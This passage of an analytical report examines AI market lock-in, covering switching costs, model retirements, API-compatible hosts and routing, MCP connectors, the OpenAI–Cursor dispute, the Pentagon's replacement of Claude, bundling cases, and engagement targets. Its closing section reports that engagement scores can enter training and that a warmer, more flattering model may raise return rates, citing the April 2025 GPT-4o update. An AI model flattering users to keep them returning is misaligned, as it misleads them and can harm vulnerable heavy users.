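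Data connectors link the model to a firm's documents, inboxes and databases. Moving them means rewriting some code and granting permissions again, and much of the permissions work comes from the firm's own security rules. Employees also have to find out what the new model gets wrong, and they would have to do this even if every provider did its best to help customers leave.

Security approvals also come from the customer or its regulator. Contracts are different because the provider writes or at least negotiates them. A discount for committing to a year's spending creates a cost of leaving that has no engineering basis.

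### When staying also means moving

Providers retire their models, so a firm can't avoid all this work by staying with one provider. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave its usual six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would shut down in its API on 11 December. OpenAI does not reroute requests to a newer model, so software that still calls GPT-5 after that will receive an error.

This changes the stay-or-switch rule. Let u be the cost of moving to the same provider's replacement model, and let a now be the monthly value of that replacement. The firm has to spend u even if it stays, so it should leave when

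(b − a) × T > s − u

The figures below are illustrative, for a firm that would gain $4,000 a month from a rival's model.

| Work | Moving to a rival | Moving to the same provider's new model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the interface code | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Rewording prompts | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Running and repairing tests | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Fine-tuning again | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rebuilding agent tools and connectors | $12,000 | $3,000 |
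| Retraining staff | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $36,000 |

Before the shutdown notice, the firm would need 15 months to recover the cost of leaving. Once it has to replace the model anyway, choosing a rival adds $24,000, which it recovers in six months. A shutdown therefore temporarily weakens lock-in, so a provider that wants to keep its customers has reason to make its upgrade easy. According to TecAdmin, most code needs only a change to the model's name. If the rest of the upgrade takes as little work, u is close to zero and the shutdown hardly helps a rival.

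A forced upgrade can also raise the bill. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. A firm that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million pays $450. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500 for the same volume. The economic theory of lock-in predicts higher prices for established customers, but this increase is weak evidence for the theory because Terra is a more capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would process the same volume for $150, if it is good enough for the firm's purpose.

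### Compatible interfaces, routing and connectors

Rivals have copied the format of OpenAI's API, which makes its customers easier to win. If the copy is close enough, a developer can switch providers by changing the model name and the address the software sends requests to, and leave most of the code alone.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured how widely hosts support interfaces compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers (the weights) so that other companies can run the models and sell access to them. The researchers tested 18 hosts in the last quarter of 2025. On average, 12.2 of them offered each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 offered it through one compatible with Anthropic's. Developers who had written software for Anthropic's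 format would have had far fewer hosts to choose from, even for the same model.

Compatibility can also be shallow. Some hosts returned a success code with a reply that was empty or contained an error message. A program designed to switch hosts after a failure might treat such a reply as an answer and never switch.

Routing services use compatibility to choose a host separately for every request. In the account that Li and colleagues give, the service first narrows the choice to hosts that support the right interface, are available, and accept a text as long as the request needs. It then picks the host with the lowest value of

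α × delay + β × price − γ × speed + δ × risk

Delay is the wait for the first token, speed is the rate at which the rest arrive, and the Greek letters are weights that depend on the task. A live chat needs a large α, while an overnight job that summarises documents needs a large β.

Routing about 1.5 million requests for the model Qwen3-32B would have cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. Routed requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 produced tokens about 90% faster on average than requests sent directly to the developer's own service. The researchers did not establish that all hosts gave equally good answers, and hosts sometimes run altered versions of a model under its usual name. Several of the researchers also work for the company behind AI Ping, which supplied the data, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

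The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduces the work of building data connectors and agent tools. Anthropic released it as an open standard in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. The owner of a system such as a customer database runs a small server program that lists the available operations and the inputs each one needs. Any AI application that supports the protocol can pass this list to its model. When the model outputs a call to one of the operations, the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. Without a common standard, five AI applications and 40 business systems could need 5 × 40 = 200 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each system needs only one implementation, or 45 in all.

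A firm that changes models can keep its MCP servers. It still has to grant the new application access and check that the new model chooses the right operation from the operations' descriptions, which may have been worded to suit the old model.

### Why companies open some layers and close others

Connectors make every assistant more useful, and no AI company could write them for all the software that businesses run. A shared standard gets other people to do that work. It helps smaller companies most, because a connector built for a larger rival's assistant also works with theirs. Anthropic was one of the smaller companies in 2024. Once enough connectors existed, OpenAI and Google gained more by using them than they could have by promoting incompatible formats of their own.

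These companies sell the model itself, so they would lose far more by opening it. DeepSeek did open its models, and Li and colleagues found that 23 of the 29 hosts listed by AI Ping offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 and 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. A customer unhappy with one host could switch to another and keep the same model, prompts and most of the tests. Competition did not make the popular models much cheaper, since most listed prices stayed within 5% of the developer's own. The hosts differed much more in speed, reliability and the length of text they accepted.

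The harness lies between these two cases. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, predicts that models and harnesses will become more tightly integrated and that companies will use access to their models against competitors. That would be lock-in created by AI companies, and open connectors would offer little protection against it because customers' working methods would depend on the harness. The prediction rests largely on a plan to leave Cursor that OpenAI has since abandoned.

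### What usage data show

OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one interface, publishes how much its customers use each model. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected the daily figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025. After removing old models and merging duplicates, he had 249 models and 16,584 daily observations. He then examined usage around the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

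Customers quickly adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Gemini models, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models did not obviously change. Neither Gemini release caused an obvious fall in use of the models Fradkin compared it with, which he interprets as growth in the market.

That interpretation may be too favorable to the Gemini models. Total use of OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in those three months, so a rival could lose business without its own use falling. If the rival would have grown from 10 billion tokens to 15 billion but stayed at 10 billion, the new release may have taken the other 5 billion. Fradkin also notes that his method assumes that no other large event happened at the same time and that a release neither drew people to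 OpenRouter nor drove them away.

The Claude result looks more like loyalty to a provider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its extended reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers who cared only about price and benchmark scores should have moved to Gemini, yet Claude remained more popular. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, its brand may have mattered, or coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last is clearly an integration barrier, and he cannot separate the three explanations with his data.

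He also found that the same application typically used several models. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. In SillyTavern, a chat application, DeepSeek and Claude led. This shows that applications multi-home, but it is weaker evidence that their users do. If half of Cline's users worked only with Claude and the other half only with Gemini, the totals would look just as mixed.

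Like all OpenRouter data, the sample covers customers who can switch easily and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and firms that connect to one provider under a contract. It therefore almost certainly understates lock-in. It also overrepresents programming and role-play applications.

The AI Ping data have a similar bias, and about 89% of the requests came from China. Demand was concentrated in a few model families. Among the 16 that Li and colleagues display, the largest accounted for 32.0% of requests and the top five for 87.4%. Older versions also stayed in use after their successors came out. DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received more requests than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B remained popular despite the later Qwen3 models.

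Li and colleagues suggest that once a firm has tested a model version and tuned its prompts to it, a better benchmark score doesn't easily persuade the firm to switch. They concede that proving this would require following the same customers over time, which their snapshot doesn't do. Even if they are right, this inertia ties customers to a model rather than a seller, since so many hosts offer the same model. A customer attached to GPT-5 has no such choice and must move when OpenAI shuts it down, however well it still works.

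### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that became popular partly because programmers could choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which already owned the AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract let the company cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and not to supply any future models in the meantime. It said Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect them. OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, so it had a commercial interest in the cutoff, whether or not that influenced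 the decision.

Cursor's customers had 76 days to prepare for losing access to OpenAI's models, and most probably needed very little of that time. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). By then he was a SpaceX executive and had reason to play down the loss. Even so, a programmer who already uses several models in one editor can replace one of them by choosing another from a menu.

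Cursor users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models would have had a harder time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes two options. They could connect their own OpenAI account and pay for each request, but this would work only for chat and for agents that run in the editor, not for automatic code completion or agents running on Cursor's servers. Or they could install Codex inside Cursor and use OpenAI's agent in place of Cursor's.

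OpenAI extended access when the cutoff deadline arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable line. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens the protections on how others can use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

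So nobody observed how long Cursor's customers would have taken to adapt. But the episode shows that a tool that supports many models protects its users from depending on any one of them only while each supplier agrees to supply the tool. Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". For more than three months, Cursor's customers could not be sure that OpenAI's models would remain available in the product.

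### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Defense Department's break with Anthropic went further, because the department eventually had to do without Claude. Hegseth's six-month deadline matched the notice OpenAI gives when it retires a model. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic disputed his authority to do so.

Several contractors stopped using Claude soon afterwards, while the armed forces kept using it in the campaign against Iran. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites reports by CNBC and the Washington Post that Claude would remain part of Maven until a replacement was ready. The contractors risked losing their military business if they kept Claude. For many of them, it may also have been a general-purpose tool and easier to replace than it was in Maven.

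In June, more than three months into the six-month deadline, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It missed the end-of-August deadline by about five weeks, and the BBC could not establish why, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting. The announcement came on 5 October, 220 days after the order.

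The 220 days are well short of the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated for certifying a replacement. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department, acting on its own secretary's orders, may have hurried through a process that would delay an ordinary contractor. The hope of a settlement may also have lengthened the move. The department could fall back on Claude for most of the seven months, so it never faced a sudden loss of service.

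Michael's answer was to use several models from then on. This takes extra work, since each workflow needs prompts and tests that work with more than one model. Suppose the firm in the earlier table could keep a second provider ready for $1,000 a month, and that doing so would cut the cost of a forced move by $50,000, from $60,000 to $10,000. The preparation would pay for itself if the chance of a forced move were above 2% a month, or roughly one in five over a year. If the firm also used the second model whenever it was cheaper or better, the expense could be worthwhile even if a forced move were much less likely.

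## Defaults, bundles and closed distribution

The Pentagon chose Claude, and Cursor's customers chose their editor. Many other people never chose an AI system, because one appeared in a phone, messaging app or office subscription they already had. Whoever controls that product decides which assistant people see first, and can increase its use regardless of the model's responses.

A company can preinstall an assistant so nobody has to download it. It can make the assistant the default, so a button or voice command opens it unless the user changes a setting. It can bundle the assistant with a subscription the customer already pays for. A company that runs a platform can also write rules that keep rival assistants off the platform. Users who dislike a preinstalled assistant can still look for another one, but these rules prevent them from finding rivals there.

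### Tying an assistant to a product people need

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. A firm that is strong in one market can use tying to win customers in a second. The classic objection is that this shouldn't be profitable. The firm already charges as much as customers will pay for the product they need, so it would have to discount the bundle to get them to accept an inferior extra.

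Suppose an office suite is worth $10 a month to a customer, has no good substitute and costs nothing to supply. The firm's own assistant is worth $4 a month to the customer, a rival's is worth $6, and each costs $2.50 a month to run. If the firm sells the suite alone, it charges $10 and the customer buys the rival's assistant separately. Now suppose the firm sells the suite only with its own assistant. The customer already has an assistant worth $4, so the rival's adds only $2 of value. That is less than it costs to run, so the rival can't profitably sell its assistant to this customer, even though it is the better one.

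At first the firm loses money too. The customer could give up the suite and buy only the rival's assistant at cost, for a gain of $3.50. Since the bundle is worth $14, the firm can charge at most $10.50 for it. Once the rival has closed down, the firm can charge the full $14.

| What the firm sells | Monthly price | Cost of running the assistant | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite alone | $10.00 | none | $10.00 |
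| The bundle, while the rival is still in business | $10.50 | $2.50 | $8.00 |
| The bundle, after the rival has closed | $14.00 | $2.50 | $11.50 |

If the rival lasts a year, the firm gives up $24 per customer and needs 16 months at the higher price to recover it. Tying therefore works best against a rival that can't survive without these customers. It could drive out a start-up but would work poorly against ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users of its own.

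Firms also bundle for harmless reasons. One login and one bill are convenient, and an assistant that can read the customer's documents may be worth more as part of the suite than on its own. If bundling raised the value of the firm's assistant from $4 to $7, the customer would be getting the better product.

### Why people keep the default

Defaults seem to keep people from switching, even though changing one often takes only a minute. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). It would have little reason to pay that much if most people chose their own search engine in the settings.

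People may not know that they can change the default. Comparing the alternatives takes longer than changing the setting, and some users may treat the default as a recommendation. Others would have chosen the same product anyway, so the default only saves them a step. We can't tell from Google's payments for default placement how large this last group is, because even a small share of searches is so valuable that Google could rationally pay billions to keep a minority of users from switching.

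AI companies also value being the default. OpenAI argued in a strategy document from late 2024 that people should be able to make ChatGPT their default on phones and computers, according to 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone*.

### Google's payments and Gemini

In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, partly through contracts that made its search engine the default. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes the remedies in the final judgment of December 2025. They limit Google's default contracts to one year, bar Google from tying its different services together, and give device makers more freedom. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and license its search results to them. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026.

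Without the ban on tying, Google could make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get another service it needs. But Judge Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The government had also proposed curbing Google's ability to promote Gemini, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Seeks to Make ChatGPT New Gateway to the Internet*. Google may still pay phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make its search engine and AI services the default, as long as the contracts are not exclusive. Mehta accepted that no other company could outbid Google. Shortly after the judgment, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to build Gemini into Siri, its voice assistant.

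Sharma concludes that the limits on default contracts are unlikely to work and puts more hope in the sharing of data and search results. By May 2026 the committee overseeing the sharing had still not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified, MacRumors reports. On 30 October Mehta said he was concerned about the delays (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

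Google wants generative AI companies excluded altogether, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the committee told the judge in November that these companies could receive Google's search results but not use them for "grounding", which means giving a model search results on which to base its answer. A chatbot company that could display the results but not ground answers in them would probably gain much less than a rival search engine.

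Both sides have appealed. Google says there is no evidence its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts, and that Apple chose its search engine for sound business reasons. The contracts were in place throughout, so nobody observed what Apple or its users would have done without them. In July the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, state enforcers asked for a ban on buying default positions, arguing that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past illegal conduct (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

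The states' argument applies to Gemini more than to any other Google product. Google earned its money in search, and the judgment lets it spend that money to make Gemini the default assistant.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

In January 2025 Microsoft began adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Existing customers got Copilot free until their subscription ended, and then Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they cancelled or chose another. For a limited time they could pick a "Classic" plan, with the old features at the old price. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, says new subscribers could no longer buy either plan without the new features.

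Copilot was therefore a default for existing customers and a tied product for new ones. In the UK, the plans with Copilot were £25 a year more expensive. Windows Latest's *Microsoft could lose 10% of global revenue over Copilot price hike* (2026) gives £59.99 for the Classic Personal plan and £84.99 for the one with Copilot, an increase of 42%. For the Family plan, the increase from £79.99 to £104.99 is 31%. For every million annual customers who let their plan renew instead of choosing Classic, Microsoft would receive an extra £25 million a year.

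In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by showing them the cheaper Classic plan only after they started to cancel. A customer who wanted to keep Word, and so never started to cancel, would not have seen that plan. The case concerns what Microsoft told subscribers, so the ACCC does not have to show that adding Copilot to the subscription was unlawful.

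Microsoft apologised a week later, saying that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" about the plan without AI (Maruccia, *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*). It emailed about three million Australian customers and offered to refund the difference to anyone who had renewed after November 2024 and now preferred Classic. At the end of July 2026 the case was still before the Federal Court, which can impose penalties and order compensation. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation on 26 June 2026, and the CMA announced its own on 29 July but has reached no conclusion on whether Microsoft broke the law.

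In these cases, a company can earn money from an assistant that customers don't use. A subscriber who never opens Copilot still pays the extra £25. That subscriber may keep paying because of Word, years of saved documents or a family's shared plan, and Copilot may play no part in the renewal.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta preinstalled its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, the messaging app it owns. The Italian competition authority (AGCM) opened a case that July. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* says Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on users by preinstalling it. In Türkiye, where the assistant arrived in October 2025, users could open it from a dedicated icon, from the search bar or by typing its name in a chat. They could not remove the icon, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On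 Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller assistants were also on WhatsApp. They used the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a company connect its own systems to the app, so people could message a chatbot as they would message a shop. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to ban companies whose main service on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant, though a shop could still use an AI model to answer its customers. The ban took effect immediately for new assistants and on 15 January 2026 for those already on the app.

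Italy's competition authority widened its case in November and ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms (AGCM, *A576*, 2025). Brazil also secured an exemption. The European Commission opened a case in December, and in March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee. In May, Meta offered them a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

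On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October. It had provisionally concluded that the fee was equivalent to the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law. The order will last until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest, EU competition chief Teresa Ribera said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Italy closed its case on 8 June because the Commission had extended its investigation to cover Italy, Armellini (2026) reports in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*.

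Meta defended the policy by saying that chatbots strained systems "not designed to support" them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI* reports two other arguments. Meta said that rivals could reach people through app stores, websites and devices. After the June order, it also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for, and it promised to appeal.

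In its full decision, published in October and summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access. According to the summary, the old terms included free service messages, so the order restores something rivals used to have. Türkiye's competition authority, which issued a similar order, found that Meta had earlier encouraged AI chat services on WhatsApp and given some of their developers technical help. That weakens the argument about technical pressure but doesn't refute it, since Meta could have welcomed a few chatbots and still been unprepared for tens of millions of ChatGPT users.

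Meta's position was harder to defend legally because it had already let the rivals in. EU law generally treats a first refusal of access as abuse only if competitors can't do without that access. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that abuse is easier to establish when a dominant company withdraws access it has already given. This could make other companies slower to open their platforms. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission require access even when a company hasn't opened its platform. On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the Act to require Google to give rival assistants equal access to features of its Android phones, with most of the measures due by 1 August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

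The WhatsApp case is an unusually clear example of a developer engineering distribution. Meta's terms determined which assistants people could message, regardless of how Meta AI treated its users. Restoring access gives people a choice of assistants, and may well put more people in daily contact with AI.

### Convenience, price and security

Companies defend these arrangements by saying that customers benefit. Someone who wants a quick answer in WhatsApp can ask Meta AI without installing anything. Copilot costs £25 a year, which is a good price for anyone who wants an assistant in Word. The CMA does not dispute that such products can be useful and says it strongly supports people adopting AI. It is concerned about whether customers had the information they needed to turn Copilot down. Customers who wanted Copilot would have lost nothing if Microsoft had shown the prices with and without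 it side by side in the renewal notice.

Meta AI would be just as easy to open if ChatGPT were in the same app, so convenience is a defence of preinstalling Meta AI but not of banning its rivals.

Security is a better reason for limiting access. An assistant that can read a phone's screen and operate other apps could do serious damage if its developer were careless or dishonest. Sharing search data can expose what people looked for, so the missing privacy safeguards matter in the Google case. Regulators can address this concern by letting the platform owner set strict requirements, as long as its own assistant has to meet them too. A requirement that applied only to rivals would be hard to distinguish from an excuse, and outsiders may struggle to judge it if only the owner understands the system.

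### Having an assistant and using it

If bundling makes people dependent on an assistant, many of those who have it should use it and struggle without it. Public figures mostly count the people who have it. The ACCC's figure of 2.7 million, for example, counts subscribers and doesn't show how many ever used Copilot. If most of them never did, the bundle exposed them to Copilot and raised their bills without making them dependent on it.

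Microsoft's refund offer partly tested how much customers valued Copilot. Those who had used it for months could give it up and get money back, so the ones who took the refund presumably didn't value it much. Doing nothing is harder to interpret, because some customers wanted to keep Copilot and others ignored the email just as they had ignored the renewal.

The strongest evidence against distribution as a general explanation is ChatGPT's size. It was well ahead of Gemini in 2026, although Google owns Android and the leading search engine. People sought out ChatGPT even though OpenAI has no phone operating system or office suite in which to preinstall it. Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT from late 2024, but only as a fallback, which can hardly account for such a lead.

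People also chose ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, where OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using it (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Where Meta AI was already available, they did so even though it had its own icon on the same screen. Still, that is only about 6% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, although the two figures come from different dates and may count use differently. This fits Meta's statement that its business API is not a key distribution channel for chatbots, at least for ChatGPT.

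This argument is much less convincing for small companies. The complaints that prompted the Commission's case came from the developer of the Poke assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. A start-up with no well-known app may depend on WhatsApp for most of its users, like the rival in the tying example that had nowhere else to sell. The ban could therefore have reduced competition without much effect on ChatGPT.

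Bundling can also produce high usage figures for an assistant even when few people rely on it. Google puts AI-written summaries in its search results, so someone looking up a train time can become a user of generative AI without choosing to, and a company could count them as one even if they scrolled past the summary. Low usage figures can also mislead, because a small group may rely heavily on an assistant that everyone else ignores.

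People's behavior when a familiar assistant disappears is more informative. OpenAI said it would take ChatGPT off WhatsApp after Meta changed its terms. Users who then installed the ChatGPT app preferred ChatGPT enough to accept the inconvenience. Those who switched to Meta AI had mainly wanted an assistant inside WhatsApp, and those who stopped using an assistant were not dependent on either. OpenAI and Meta each hold part of the data that would show how many of the 50 million users did each.

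## Engagement targets and how they enter training

ChatGPT built its lead without being bundled with a phone or office suite, so OpenAI had to give people reasons to keep opening the app. Companies measure this with engagement metrics, such as the number of users who return each day. These metrics don't change a model's answers by themselves, but a company can let them do so in two ways. It can train the model on a score that rises when users are pleased, or it can make several versions and release the one that brings the most people back. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented example that probably involved both.

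### What subscriptions and advertising reward

A company that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to prolong conversations. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the US. Every extra answer uses computing power that the fee has to cover, so the most profitable subscriber is one who renews but seldom asks anything. But people who seldom use a product tend to cancel it, so the company still wants subscribers to come back regularly.

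Real plans are not entirely flat-rate because they have usage limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with a billing error in users' favour. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra version. Gupta points out in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that reaching limits sooner could encourage heavy users to buy credits or a more expensive plan.

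Companies can also charge for emotional attachment. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, used OpenAI's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that staff argued over whether to keep supplying Replika, and that the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

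Advertising brings in money with each conversation. OpenAI began showing ads in the US in February 2026 and had extended them to 89 countries by 21 October (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). They appear only on the Free and Go plans (Geo News, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*, 2026). OpenAI selects ads based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads, although users can turn this personalisation off (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*). Stored chats can therefore make the ads more relevant, as well as the answers.

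During the first US test, media buyers reportedly heard a price of about $60 per 1,000 views. At that price, if a user had 100 extra chats in a month and a fifth of them carried an ad, OpenAI would receive $1.20. If answering the 100 chats cost 50 cents, it would make 70 cents on a Free user and lose 50 cents on a subscriber whose plan has no ads. (The cost is illustrative, and most campaigns now pay for clicks or results, so the income also depends on what people do after seeing an ad.)

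Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that New Street Research expects commercial chats on ChatGPT to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of all chats that carry ads rises from 20% to 28%. If "commercial" chats are the ones with ads, the forecast assumes that the total number of chats will grow almost sixfold, from about 230 billion to about 1,360 billion. The larger share of chats with ads would account for only a 1.4-fold increase.

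So far advertising is a small part of OpenAI's income. It reached an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar gave a figure of $3 billion, but she had annualised the sales of a single day, Cyber Monday, and said she didn't want to "oversell" the number. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), so even $3 billion would be about 6% of it. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, so advertising revenue can't have been the immediate reason for releasing the GPT-4o update, though OpenAI was already measuring how often people came back.

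### Why return rates matter to OpenAI

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who had judged their work by whether a research demonstration impressed people, objected and asked why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

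In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who could see it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then. If the average user used it on three days a week, it had about 343 million users a day. OpenAI could then reach its goal by finding 40 million new weekly users, or by getting existing ones to use ChatGPT on an average of 3.15 days a week instead of three. A warmer or more flattering model might bring about that slight change of habit as easily as a more useful one.

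OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable, since few people return to a useless product, but people also return to things that are bad for them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that counts every return as a success also counts the returns of users who are doing badly.

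Because of the study, safety researchers also suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the suggestion lapsed until months later, when reports of severe effects on some users came out. They found no evidence that anyone rejected the idea to protect usage, but their account suggests that a feature that would lower usage needed a stronger case than its supporters could make at the time.

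When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust above revenue, according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI outlines ad testing plans for ChatGPT free and Go tiers*. Not optimising for time spent is compatible with the Code Orange goal, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning counts as a daily user but adds very little time.

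The targets have not locked in paying customers. OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Subscribers who cancel may keep using the free version, so the cancellations are better evidence against lock-in to the subscription than against reliance on ChatGPT.

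The main target has since changed. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and paused the company's advertising plans so that staff could improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. A year later, ahead of a planned stock market listing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that discounted revenue would replace the number of users as the most important measure, and that every project would begin with an estimate of its effect on revenue, according to UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, a Taiwanese account of a memo that Bloomberg obtained. A revenue target might favour coding tools for businesses, where flattery is of little use, or more conversations that can carry ads.

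### The plan for the first half of 2025

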